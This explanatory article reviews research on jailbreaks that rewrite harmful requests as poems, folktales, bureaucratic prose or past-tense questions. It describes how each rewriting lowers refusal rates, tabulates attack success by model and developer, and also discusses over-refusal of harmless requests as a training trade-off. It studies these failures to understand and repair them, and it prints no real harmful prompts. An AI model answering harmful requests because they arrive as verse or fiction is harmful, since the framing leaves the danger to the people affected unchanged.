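# Why Rewriting Requests as Poems or Stories Weakens AI Refusals: Four Explanations Compared

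## Refusal training, literary form, and the four explanations

Large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write text by predicting what comes next, and their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or building a weapon. Researchers call a prompt that gets past this training a jailbreak. Many jailbreaks are elaborate, but a very simple kind rewrites the request as a poem, folktale or script without changing what it asks for. Models then refuse less often, and some refuse far less often. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested this with verse on 25 models in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*.

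Why rewriting a request as a poem or story weakens refusals is an open question. Safety training may have included too few poems. Refusals may depend on particular words that a poem leaves out. Metaphor may make the harm harder for the model to detect. Or the model may have learned from human writing that art is allowed to deal with forbidden subjects. All four explanations seem plausible, and telling them apart requires some background on how models learn to refuse.

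### How a model comes to refuse

A model's training begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous and varied body of text. That text includes verse, fables and film scripts, so the model learns to read and write them. Very little at this stage teaches it to refuse requests.

Models learn to refuse during post-training, which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes as the part that turns a predictive text model into an AI assistant. Most companies keep their training data private, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for the Allen Institute for AI's open models, and it shows how small a part of that training concerns refusal. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The next large step was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses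 to example prompts. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version, 89,642 of the 2,268,468 fine-tuning examples, about 4%, came from safety collections. If each safety example averaged a thousand tokens, there would be one safety token for roughly every 66,000 tokens of pretraining.

Preference training came next. It uses two answers to each prompt, one marked as chosen and one as rejected, and shifts the model towards the chosen one. Safety collections supplied 11,881 of the 200,000 prompts, about 6%. Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen answer from a fairly large model and the rejected answer from a much smaller one, whatever the subject, so a safety prompt gave clear training only to the extent that the two models handled it differently. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and a scoring program or another model rewards the good ones. Olmo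 3's roughly 100,000 prompts for that stage covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category.

Other developers divide the work differently, and some use reinforcement learning to teach refusal, with rewards based on human ratings or a written set of principles. Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, point out that all these methods show the model examples of prompts and responses with some signal of which behaviour is preferred. But Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three methods and found that the method, and not only the data, shapes how a model computes a refusal internally. "Refusal training" is a convenient name for the family of procedures that teach a model to decline harmful requests.

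WildJailbreak, one of the collections used to train Olmo 3, contains direct harmful requests, disguised ones, and, according to *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The harmless prompts are included because too much safety tuning leads a model to refuse innocent questions, even though a small number of safety demonstrations can make it safer. *RISA* (2026) describes this trade-off in its survey of training methods. A developer therefore has to use a limited number of examples to teach the model both what to refuse and what to answer.

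*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) named two ways in which refusal training can fail, and most later work on literary rewriting uses its terms. Mismatched generalization happens when a request falls within the broad range of text that the model understands from pretraining but outside the narrower range on which it learned to refuse. The safety behaviour is not triggered, and the model follows the request. Competing objectives arise because developers also train the model to follow instructions and continue text naturally. A prompt can make these aims conflict with refusal and override it.

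### What a rewriting changes, and how to count the effect

A literary form shift means rewriting a request as verse, a story, a script or another literary genre while keeping what it asks for. The plain request and its rewriting form a matched pair. Bisconti and colleagues used two sets of poems in their 2025 study. They wrote 20 by hand (the curated poems), and a model, DeepSeek-R1, produced 1,200 by turning prompts from a standard safety benchmark into verse (the converted poems). The pairs may not match exactly because, as Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge, putting a sentence into verse nearly always changes its meaning a little. If the poem asks for something vaguer or milder than the prose did, part of any change in refusal comes from that difference.

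The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that receive an answer judged unsafe. Suppose a researcher sends one model 50 harmful requests in prose and the same 50 rewritten as poems. If 5 of the prose requests and 20 of the poems get unsafe answers, the rate rises from 10% to 40%. That is an increase of 30 percentage points, or fourfold. A second model might go from 1 unsafe answer to 4, or from 2% to 8%. This increase is also fourfold, but it is only 6 percentage points, so how the two models compare depends on which figure is reported.

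A low attack success rate can also reflect answers that were not refusals. In the 2025 study, three of the 25 models under test judged each answer by majority vote, and people checked a sample. Answers were rated safe if they refused the request, but also if they discussed the poem's imagery in general terms and gave no harmful information. A model that misunderstands the request in a poem therefore scores the same as one that understands it and refuses. Wei and colleagues had used a separate "unclear" category for answers that were neither refusals nor on topic, which is useful for studying causes because it helps distinguish confusion from caution.

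Literary rewritings also differ in what they alter. Some change only the style, through line breaks, metre, rhyme or unusual vocabulary. Others add a frame, making the request part of a story and attributing the dangerous material to a character. A rewriting can also change the task, asking the model to interpret a text instead of giving instructions. The curated poems mostly change the style, with some narrative framing, and each still ends in an explicit instruction. The later folktale experiments change style, frame and task together. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) puts the request inside a short science-fiction story and asks for a literary analysis of the story, so its results do not necessarily apply to poetry.

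### Directions and probes

Some of the evidence comes from measurements inside models. When a model reads a prompt, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes that list through a stack of layers, each of which revises it. Qwen3-14B, the open model that Sorokoletova and colleagues study, has 40 layers.

A direction in the space of possible activations is like north on a map. We can say how far north a town lies without knowing anything else about it, and we can likewise measure how far a prompt's activations lie along a direction. Researchers usually find a direction by comparing activations on two kinds of prompt, such as requests that the model refuses and requests that it answers. A refusal direction is one that they can add to the activations or remove from them to control whether the model refuses. The methods that *Discern Truth from Falsehood*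 (2026) uses for comparison include some that control refusal in this way.

A harmfulness direction tracks whether the model represents a request as harmful, regardless of how it responds. A person can recognise a request as improper and still grant it, and a model might do something similar, so it helps to measure recognition and refusal separately.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. The researcher labels some prompts (poem or prose, refused or answered), and the probe learns how much weight to give each number in the activations so that the weighted total separates the two groups. If it then sorts new prompts correctly, the activations contained that information in an accessible form. A probe alone cannot show whether the model uses the information. It may also learn some other difference between the groups. In Sorokoletova and colleagues'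 data, the poems are on average 3.3 times as long as the prose, so a probe trained to detect poetry without controlling for length could end up detecting length instead.

### The model that refuses cake recipes

Bisconti and colleagues kept their real prompts private and printed a harmless poem about a baker and a layer cake instead. As a hypothetical running example, suppose a developer has decided that its model must never explain how to bake a cake. After refusal training, the model turns down every ordinary request for a cake recipe. A user then tries four versions of the request.

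| Version | In verse | Words like "cake" and "flour" | Figurative imagery | Presented as fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | no | kept | no | no |
| Literal verse | yes | kept | no | no |
| Metaphorical verse | yes | mostly gone | yes | slightly |
| Story | no | kept | no | yes |

The literal verse asks for a cake recipe in rhyming lines and calls everything by its name. The metaphorical verse speaks of a soft tower that rises in a hot, dark room, and asks how its floors come to be. In the story an old baker teaches her apprentice, and the user wants her lesson in full. (A variant hands the model a finished tale and asks it to explain what the baker taught, which changes the task too.)

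The coverage explanation attributes the weakness to the training examples. It holds that they included thousands of cake requests in prose but hardly any in verse or stories, so the model never learned to refuse requests in those forms, even though it can understand them. If so, a poem that asks for the recipe literally should be enough to get it.

According to the wording explanation, the model learned mainly to refuse prompts containing "cake", "bake" and "recipe", rather than requests for cake recipes. Metaphorical verse gets past the refusal because it lacks those words. If so, literal verse should fail, and a prose request that avoids the same words should succeed.

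The harm-salience explanation holds that the model estimates how forbidden a request is from its meaning as well as its vocabulary. On this account, describing a cake as a soft tower makes the estimate too low to produce a refusal. But the model must identify the tower as a cake at some point, or it could not supply the recipe. That identification would have to come too late, or be too weak, to affect the decision.

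If the licence explanation is right, the model recognises what the cake stands for, but it has learned to allow content in stories and poems that it would refuse if asked for directly. It treats the baker's lesson as a permitted scene. The story version should get past the refusal even though every word in it is plain.

Such a licence could come from pretraining text or from developers. Pretraining text is full of crime novels and murder ballads, and Bisconti and colleagues note in their 2026 folktale study that anthropologists have described tales as socially approved containers for dangerous material. Developers also encourage some of it deliberately. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) list refusing to engage with fiction among the faults of an overcautious model. They write that creative writing can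 explore crime or torture and have great value, but warn that some people will use it "as a shield". The same list includes judging a request harmful by its superficial features, which is close to how models behave according to the wording explanation.

Competing objectives is easy to confuse with the licence explanation, but it is not a fifth explanation on the same footing as the four. A model with a licence has no conflict to resolve, because the rule it has learned permits the baker's lesson. Under competing objectives, the tendency to refuse is still there, but the tendency to finish the assigned task (complete the tale, analyse the plot) outweighs it. The two look the same from outside because the model gives the recipe in both cases.

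### Why the explanations are hard to separate

Several of the explanations could be true together. In their work on the folktales, Bisconti and colleagues associate poems mainly with mismatched generalization and tales with competing objectives, but add that both mechanisms probably operate in both forms. Coverage is a claim about the training data, while the other three explanations describe something the model learned from its training, so coverage can be the cause of one of the others. If every cake request in training used the word "cake", training would not have pushed the model to learn anything subtler than the word. In that case the coverage and wording explanations would both be right, and an experiment designed to choose between them would be badly posed.

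A metaphorical poem differs from the prose version of the same request in form, vocabulary, imagery and genre, and usually in length. When a model answers the poem but refuses the prose, any of these differences could be responsible. The 2025 study did not isolate them and lists this among its limitations. Federico Pierucci, who co-wrote the study, said in DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) that the team was still trying to find out whether the verse, the rhyme or the metaphor has the main effect.

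The literal verse and the story are meant to address this by changing one thing at a time, but they only partly succeed. Sorokoletova and colleagues note that replacing a poem's rhyme scheme also disturbs its sound, syntax, rhythm and choice of words. Even the literal verse about the cake has this problem, because a writer who needs a rhyme for "flour" will bring in "hour" or "tower", which slightly changes the wording of the request.

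## How much literary form changes refusal rates

Most measurements of the effect come from one group, Icaro Lab, which belongs to the company DEXAI and works with Sapienza University of Rome. For the 2025 poetry study, Bisconti and colleagues took 1,200 harmful prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark published by the consortium MLCommons. They sent each prompt to 25 models from nine developers, once in prose and once rewritten as a poem. The models gave unsafe answers to 8.08% of the prose prompts and 43.07% of the poems, a little over five times the prose rate.

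The 20 curated poems had a higher rate, 62%. In eWeek's *AI's Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks*, Bisconti says that he and five colleagues wrote them, and that the results may be understated because they are bad poets. The 62% is hard to interpret because the study gives no rate for the same 20 requests in prose, and many models might have answered some of them in any form. The caption on the results also calls the poems the "Top 20", so the team may have written more and kept the ones that worked.

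A later experiment suggests that the curated poems' missing prose baseline matters. Sorokoletova and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B 20 pairs of poems and prose requests from the same four risk areas as the curated poems (weapons of mass destruction, cyber-offence, manipulation, and loss of control over AI systems) and labelled the answers by hand. The model answered 7 of the poems and 6 of the prose versions unsafely. On the 1,200 converted poems and their prose originals, the same model's rate of unsafe answers rose from 10.44% for prose to 46.92% for verse. Twenty pairs are too few to rule out a real effect of verse, but 6 in 20 is a high rate for prose. The converted poems are better evidence because they have a prose baseline for every model.

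One of the three judge models in the poetry study, DeepSeek-R1, had also written the converted poems. To check the grading, five people supplied 2,100 labels for 600 answers, and Bisconti and colleagues describe the agreement as strong. Those 600 answers are about 1% of the total, although the figure in the study's introduction is 5%. Grading errors would largely cancel out of the comparison if they affected prose and verse equally, but they may not. Replies that mix comments on imagery with technical detail are harder to grade than flat refusals, and poems probably attract more of these mixed replies.

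Bisconti and colleagues think their rates are, if anything, too low. Their judges rated a smaller share of answers to the prose prompts unsafe than the 20.11% that MLCommons reported with its own evaluator. But that comparison is weak evidence of how accurately the judges rated replies to poems, and the team also cites research in which judge models labelled too many answers unsafe.

The tables in the study are more reliable than the text around them. The abstract reports that the rate of unsafe answers rose by up to 18 times, while the introduction says up to three times. In the table, Qwen3-Max's rate rises from 2.93% to 55.44%, which is nearly nineteenfold. The text puts Claude models at 45–55% on the curated poems, but the table lists 10%, 35% and 45%. The text also describes an effect on all the models, but Claude Haiku 4.5's rate was lower for verse prompts than for prose, falling from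 2.27% to 0.60%, or from about 27 prompts to about 7.

### Developers, model sizes and hazards

The effect varied enormously between developers. These are the rates for the benchmark prompts and the converted poems:

| Developer | Prose (%) | Verse (%) | Rise in points | Verse ÷ prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.90 | 72.04 | 62.15 | 7.3 |
| Google | 8.86 | 65.76 | 56.91 | 7.4 |
| Qwen | 6.32 | 62.20 | 55.87 | 9.8 |
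| Mistral AI | 21.89 | 70.65 | 48.76 | 3.2 |
| Moonshot AI | 6.05 | 52.20 | 46.15 | 8.6 |
| Meta | 8.32 | 46.51 | 38.19 | 5.6 |
| xAI | 11.88 | 34.99 | 23.11 | 2.9 |
| OpenAI | 1.76 | 8.71 | 6.95 | 4.9 |
| Anthropic | 2.11 | 5.24 | 3.12 | 2.5 |

OpenAI's models look robust if we measure the increase in the share of prompts they answered in percentage points, but much less so if we measure it as a multiple, because they answered so few prose prompts to begin with. Mistral's models already answered more than a fifth of the prose prompts, so even a large percentage-point increase only about tripled their rate.

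A low rate of unsafe answers to prose prompts does not predict a low rate on poems. Qwen3-Max and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 2.93% and 2.27% of the prose prompts, but their rates on the poems differed by almost 55 percentage points. The coverage explanation would have to attribute such gaps to differences in how developers trained their models.

Bisconti and colleagues also report that smaller models refuse poems more often than larger ones from the same developer. This holds for GPT-5, where the rates of unsafe answers to converted poems are 1.47% for the nano version, 3.73% for mini and 6.14% for the full model. On the curated poems, however, the same ordering is based on only zero, one and two unsafe answers out of 20. Claude Haiku 4.5 also did better than the two larger Claude models. But OpenAI's open-weight models show the opposite, with 23.26% for gpt-oss-20b and 8.94%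 for the much larger gpt-oss-120b. The three Gemini models are within two percentage points of each other on the converted poems. Qwen's smaller model gave more unsafe answers than its larger one to the converted poems but fewer to the curated ones. The suggestion that small models fail to decode the metaphor, which matters for the harm-salience explanation, is therefore based on a rather inconsistent pattern.

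The rise is much more consistent across types of harm. The rate went up by at least 24 points in each of AILuminate's 12 hazard categories. It rose most for privacy requests, from 8.07% to 52.78%, and least for requests for sexual content, from 11.90% to 36.54%. The licence explanation might predict some unevenness, since literature treats some forbidden subjects more freely than others. Among the curated poems, the six about cyber-offence averaged 78% and the three about manipulation averaged 44%. Each poem covers a different request, so one badly written poem could lower the average for its category.

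### Folktales and five other genres

In January 2026 the same laboratory published its folktale study, for which Bisconti and colleagues wrote 40 short cyberpunk stories and tested them on the 25 models from the poetry study plus a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. Each story contained a harmful procedure, and the prompt asked for an analysis using the method of Vladimir Propp, a Russian folklorist who divided tales into a fixed set of recurring functions, such as the hero receiving a magical object.

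The headline result is 71.3% unsafe answers, but it is unclear which tales it covers. The caption on the model-by-model results refers to all 40, while the captions on the results by developer, model size and hazard refer to the ten best-performing prompts. Both sets of results have the same overall rate, and averaging the model-by-model results gives nearly the same figures as the developer table (exactly 50% for OpenAI's five models in both cases), so they probably describe the same data.

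The individual rates do not settle which caption is right. Qwen3-Max has a rate of 94%, which is impossible if it answered each tale once. With 40 tales, the nearest possible rates are 92.5% and 95%, and with ten tales, only multiples of 10% are possible. If the ten-prompt captions are correct, the other 30 tales did worse and the average for the full set is below 71.3%, so it is safest to treat 71.3% as an upper limit. The study also has no prose baseline, although its first hypothesis was that the tales would do better than the same requests in direct or fictional prose.

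Some models that handled the poems safely gave unsafe answers to the tales. GPT-5 nano gave no unsafe answers to the 20 curated poems but answered 38% of the tales unsafely. Model size made little difference, with unsafe answer rates of 71.8% for large models, 72.3% for medium ones and 66.4% for small ones. When models refused, they usually declined the analysis in general terms or gave a minimal reply. They rarely pointed out the harmful content in the story, so a refusal is weak evidence that the model had detected it.

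In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (April 2026), Galisai, Cifani and colleagues extended the method to five genres, none of them verse, and added a prose baseline. They again started from AILuminate prompts and had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite them as cyberpunk tales, bureaucratic prose, fragmentary texts, archaic theological debates and stream-of-consciousness memoirs. Each rewriting came with an interpretive task, such as reconstructing the meaning of the fragments or resolving the debate.

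Across 31 models, the original prompts received unsafe answers 3.84% of the time. For the prompts rewritten in five genres, the rate ranged from 36.83% for memoirs to 64.68% for theological debates. Bureaucratic prose, one of the five, therefore reached at least 36.83%, though few readers would call it art. Galisai and colleagues give the overall rate for rewritten prompts as 55.14% in one place and 55.75% in another. In another small inconsistency, their list of models omits MiniMax M2.7, which has results, and includes GPT-5.4 nano, which has none.

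Results again differed widely between developers. Anthropic's models answered 16.73% of the rewritten prompts unsafely, the lowest rate of any developer, while several developers had rates above 65%. Among individual models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 9.2% unsafely and Gemini 3 Flash Preview 81.0%. The relation between model size and unsafe answers that Bisconti and colleagues had reported for poems was no clearer here. GPT-5.4 mini had a lower rate than GPT-5.4, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a lower rate than the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview.

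Five models appear in all three studies, which allows a rough comparison. The figures are percentages of unsafe answers.

| Model | Benchmark prose | Converted poems | Curated poems | Folktales | Five genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.27 | 0.60 | 10 | 33 | 25.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.82 | 8.94 | 50 | 57 | 55.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.88 | 23.26 | 65 | 77 | 59.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.14 | 43.44 | 70 | 88 | 63.6 |
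| Llama 4 Scout | 11.52 | 49.61 | 70 | 94 | 61.5 |

The columns for the converted poems and the five genres are the most comparable, since a model rewrote prompts from the same benchmark for both. From the poems to the genres, the rate rises from about 9% to about 56% for gpt-oss-120b and from under 1% to about 25% for Claude Haiku 4.5. It rises much less for the Llama models, which had already answered many of the poems. So the newer rewritings contain something that works on models that poems hardly affect. The interpretive task is an obvious candidate, although the judges and the selection of prompts also changed.

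The ranking of hazards changes from study to study. Manipulation had the lowest rate of unsafe answers among the curated poems (44%) and the highest among the tales (95%). In the five-genre benchmark, manipulation, cyber-offence and weapons of mass destruction all fall between 54% and 58%. Models can also differ widely on the same hazard. Weapons requests had the highest average of the three in that benchmark, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave no unsafe answers to them.

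### What changed along with the form

All these comparisons treat the rewritten prompt as the same request in a different form. In practice, several other things changed with it.

Length might affect refusal rates by itself. The converted poems are much longer than the prose, and none of the three studies tested plain prose padded to match. Galisai and colleagues suggest that other jailbreaks, which use noisy or intricate prompts, work because post-training includes too few long examples.

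Rewriting a prompt can also change its meaning. In the poetry study, Bisconti and colleagues checked that each poem still belonged to its original hazard category, and fewer than 1% failed. This check is loose, because a poem that asked about ovens in general would still count as baking even if the original prompt had asked for a cake recipe. Grading the answers for harmful detail limits the effect on the results, since a harmless reply to a softened request should count as safe.

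The most serious problem is that the instruction for converting prompts into poems required more than a change of style. The 2025 study says that it manipulated only style and introduced no other obfuscation. But the instruction, which Sorokoletova and colleagues published in May 2026, also required a disguise. It required the poem to request practical guidance too, so poems converted from milder prose prompts requested more than the originals did.

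The 35-point rise therefore reflects the combined effect of verse and deliberate disguise. DeepSeek-R1 was instructed to write metaphorical verse, like the metaphorical version in the cake example, and the study included no literal verse for comparison.

The tales and the five-genre benchmark change the kind of work the user asks for as well as the literary form. Changing the task can affect refusals a great deal even in plain prose. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) edited 116 requests related to research misconduct and compared the responses of eight models. Turning requests to do something into questions about whether it was acceptable raised refusals from 52% to 88%, even though the models recognised the requests as misconduct throughout. This 36-point increase is about as large as the drop in refusals from converting requests into poems. Part of the tales'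 effect could also come from a change in the task.

Framing has a similar influence. *DeflectBench* (2026) asked models for misleading arguments under seven framings, such as a direct request, a political campaign and an educational exercise. Refusal rates varied sharply with the framing but hardly at all with the subject of the argument. Claude refused most direct requests for a personal attack on an opponent, but almost none framed as coaching. Neither of these experiments used literary form. When a story changes the style, the frame and the task at once, the changes in frame and task could account for most of its success.

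The grading in the five-genre benchmark may further widen the gap of about 51 points between the original and rewritten prompts. Galisai and colleagues told their judge models to mark an answer unsafe whenever they were uncertain. A long interpretation of a theological debate leaves more room for uncertainty than a short refusal, so the rule probably raises the rate of answers marked unsafe more for the rewritten prompts than for the originals. It seems unlikely to account for the whole gap.

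### Unreleased prompts and missing replications

Outsiders cannot easily check the poems for these problems because Icaro Lab has not published them. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, a post on Schneier on Security, that the team should release its data. A commenter on the post pointed out that most of the authors have ties to DEXAI, which sells services related to ethical AI, and so have a commercial interest in the subject.

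In the folktale study, Bisconti and colleagues explain that they withheld material for safety, because the prompts and the models' answers are harmful in themselves and a full description would make the method easy to copy. They consider researchers' requests for access case by case. The concern is reasonable, but without the prompts readers can't judge whether a poem and its prose version contain the same request, and the whole comparison depends on that. The conversion instruction, which was published later, shows how much a missing detail can matter.

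Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, makes a similar complaint and adds that using models both to write the poems and to judge the answers makes the results hard to audit. The paper is a commentary and contains no experiment. Its main point is that nobody had tested Portuguese, a language with its own verse forms and possibly fewer safety examples in training. Queiroz wants future tests to vary metre and rhythm systematically, which the 2025 study did not do. He also proposes testing experimental prose in the tradition of Gertrude Stein and James Joyce, which would be a useful comparison because it is at least as strange as a poem but has no line breaks or rhyme. He criticises the study for lacking a breakdown by model and risk category, but its tables give both.

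Queiroz noted in 2025 that no one had independently replicated the findings, and that still appears to be true. All three studies share authors and tested models with a single message through their developers' standard interfaces. The newest models tested date from spring 2026, and there seem to be no comparable results for later ones.

### Facts that an explanation must account for

- Models gave unsafe answers to far more converted poems than prose prompts, but the poems combined verse with disguise.
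- The effect differs enormously between models that refuse plain requests about equally often, and Claude Haiku 4.5 became slightly safer in verse.
- Bureaucratic prose and theological debate also weaken refusals, at least when the prompt adds an interpretive task.
- Some models that resist poems give way to tales.
- Every hazard category in the poetry study rose, but which kind of harm gets through most often changes with the genre.
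- Larger models are more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others.

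## Explanation one: safety training did not cover verse and scripts

The simplest explanation for these facts is that refusal training included too little verse and too few stories. Wei and colleagues proposed mismatched generalization in 2023 as an explanation for jailbreaks in general, and this coverage explanation applies their idea to literature.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" argues that when pretraining covers a kind of prompt but safety training does not, the model responds "but without safety considerations". This is a strong claim, because it means that whatever would have led the model to refuse is never triggered, not that the model weighs the harm and helps anyway.

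### Encoded requests in 2023

Wei and colleagues' main example was Base64, a standard way of encoding text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two of the strongest models of the time, could read it, probably because their pretraining data included it. Their safety training data probably contained no requests in Base64. Wei and colleagues sent the models 32 harmful prompts from the developers' own safety tests, encoded in Base64, with an instruction to answer in Base64 too. GPT-4 answered 11 and Claude v1.3 answered 12. When the same prompts were in ordinary English, GPT-4 answered one and Claude v1.3 answered none.

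The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only one of the encoded prompts. About nine in ten of its replies were confused or off topic, and it could not handle a harmless encoded request either. This fits the theory, since a model can only be vulnerable to requests in a form it can read. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models might become more vulnerable, because their abilities would grow faster than the range of inputs their safety training covers.

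The same table includes tests in which only the request was in Base64 and the answer could be in plain English. GPT-4 answered three of the 32 prompts in one version of this test and five in another, while Claude answered none in the first and one in the second. So both models refused most of the encoded requests, although their developers had probably never trained them on any. Most of the effect came from combining an encoded request with an encoded answer. Wei and colleagues compare the effect of the encoded answer to that of dictating the answer's opening words, a trick they class under competing objectives. Their leading example of mismatched generalization therefore seems to depend partly on competing objectives.

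Wei and colleagues also used the theory to design new jailbreaks, many of which worked. This shows that the theory is useful for finding failures, but not that it correctly identifies their cause. They acknowledged that they could confirm the theory only indirectly, because the developers kept their training data private.

### A toy model of coverage

A small calculation makes the idea precise enough to test. Suppose we could measure how far a prompt lies from any other text. Let *p* be its distance from the nearest pretraining text, and *s* its distance from the nearest training example of a refusal. Suppose also that each unit of distance halves what the model has learned. Then:

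- chance that the model is able to answer = 2^(−p)
- chance that it refuses = 2^(−s)
- chance of an unsafe answer = 2^(−p) × (1 − 2^(−s))

The last line multiplies two chances because the model must both be able to answer and fail to refuse. The table applies this, using invented numbers, to the developer who has forbidden cake recipes.

| Form of the cake request | *p* | *s* | Able to answer | Refuses | Unsafe answers | Unsafe answers after verse refusals are added |
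|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prose | 0 | 0.1 | 100% | 93% | 7% | 7% |
| Literal verse | 0.1 | 1.0 | 93% | 50% | 47% | 6% |
| Song lyrics | 0.1 | 1.2 | 93% | 44% | 53% | 18% |
| Film script | 0.1 | 1.5 | 93% | 35% | 60% | 60% |
| Obscure cipher | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6% | 3% | 6% | 6% |

Plain prose and the cipher have almost the same rate because the model refuses the prose and can't read the cipher. The problem is in the middle rows, where the model is fluent but has had little training in refusing.

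In the last column, the developer has added refusals of cake requests in literal verse, which lowers *s* for verse to 0.1. Song lyrics resemble verse, so their distance also falls, to 0.3. The script is still closer to the prose examples than to the new ones, so its distance stays the same.

Experiments can test this explanation. If it is right, an unfamiliar form should weaken refusals even when every hazardous word stays in place, because the explanation does not depend on the words used. Adding refusals of requests written as poems to the training data should restore refusals for poems and for similar forms, such as songs, but not for dissimilar ones, such as scripts.

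Much depends on the assumption that one unit of distance halves the chance of refusal. If halving it took ten units, the model would refuse 93% of the literal-verse requests even with no verse in its safety data. The coverage explanation therefore requires both that safety data contained little verse and that refusals learned from prose do not generalize well to verse.

### Changing the form and keeping the words

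Even a change as small as switching to the past tense can weaken refusals. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did these things in the past, which usually leaves the hazardous words in place. They made up to 20 attempts at each request and counted a success if any attempt got an unsafe answer. The success rate rose from 1% to 88% for GPT-4o, from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 0% to 27% for Llama-3 8B. Allowing 20 attempts inflates these rates, but GPT-4o's was already 57% after one.

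A change of form, such as putting a request in the past tense, can weaken refusals without adding metaphor or literary quality and without removing the incriminating words. It is less clear that a gap in safety training explains this. That explanation requires past-tense requests to have been rare in the safety data, which outsiders cannot check. The rewriting also softens some requests, because explaining how people did something requires less than writing a guide to it.

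Results for the future tense raise a further doubt, because rewriting requests in that tense worked less well than using the past tense on every model. Future-tense requests succeeded only 5% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPT-3.5 Turbo they succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 74% for the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two possible reasons. Safety data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, which would be a coverage effect. Or models may treat questions about history as more innocent, which is unrelated to missing examples and closer to the licence explanation.

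Their tests of o1-mini and o1-preview, early OpenAI models that reason before answering, give some support to the idea that models treat questions about the past as harmless. Past-tense requests succeeded 84% of the time on o1-mini and 78% on o1-preview, though the answers were often less specific. In successful cases, the summary of the model's reasoning tended to acknowledge that the request might be harmful and then go ahead because the question was historical. If those summaries reflect what the model computed, it considered safety but reached the wrong conclusion, so the phrase "without safety considerations" does not describe these responses.

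In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) added an instruction about the style of the answer to 50 harmful requests, leaving the original wording unchanged. Asking for Shakespearean English raised the rate of unsafe answers by an average of 28.7 percentage points across 36 models, and the rate rose in 31 of them. Asking for a news story added 13.4 points, a poem 10.2 and a list 1.5.

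Shakespearean English is surely rarer in safety data than lists are, so the two ends of this ranking fit the coverage explanation. The evidence from poems is weaker. Only 19 of the 36 models got worse at all, and the average rise is less than a third of that for the converted poems. The comparison is rough, though, because these requests asked for verse but were not written in verse. A poem may also leave less room for harmful detail than a page of prose.

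### Familiar styles can fail too

Another of Xiao and colleagues' results is harder to square with the toy model. They took 2,134 harmful requests from existing benchmarks and stripped each one to its core subject, so that a request to "create a list of" something became just the something. Of the 36 models, 32 gave more unsafe answers to the full requests than to the stripped ones. (Part of this may be because a bare phrase like "chocolate cake" doesn't clearly ask for anything.)

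For earlier OLMo models, whose training data are also public, they then counted how often pairs of adjacent words from each style phrase appeared in the instruction-tuning data. The styles that weakened refusals were more common in those data than the styles that did not. If unfamiliarity caused the failures, they should have been less common.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many harmless requests in one style comes to associate that style with harmlessness. This modifies the coverage explanation without overturning it, since refusal might depend on the balance of examples near a prompt as well as the distance to the nearest refusal. Suppose the ten training examples most similar to a cake request in verse are nine harmless poems that the model learned to answer and one refusal. The model has then had plenty of practice with verse, but nearly all of it in answering requests.

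To test whether the style of training data affects safety, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless instructions in a single style and measured its safety in several styles. Unsafe answers rose most sharply when the harmful request had the same style as the training data, whether lists or poems. The rise was much smaller when part of the training set had no added style. Fine-tuning on a mixture of styles reduced safety the least overall.

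In a further test with list requests, the effect largely persisted when the harmful requests were worded differently but still asked for a list. The model had learned something about the kind of output requested, since a shared opening phrase could not explain the effect.

Xiao and colleagues controlled the training data, so their result is better causal evidence than any comparison of finished models. It shows that an excess of harmless examples in a style can weaken refusals in that style, but not that this is why commercial models answer harmful requests written as poems. That explanation is still plausible, because people often ask chatbots for birthday verses and developers seldom have reason to write refusals to those requests.

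### Repairing one form

After finding the past-tense weakness, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried to fix it with more training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with the same short refusal, and mixed in ordinary conversations. Then they tested the model on 50 other harmful requests and counted how often it refused harmless requests on similar topics.

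| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | Past-tense requests answered unsafely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

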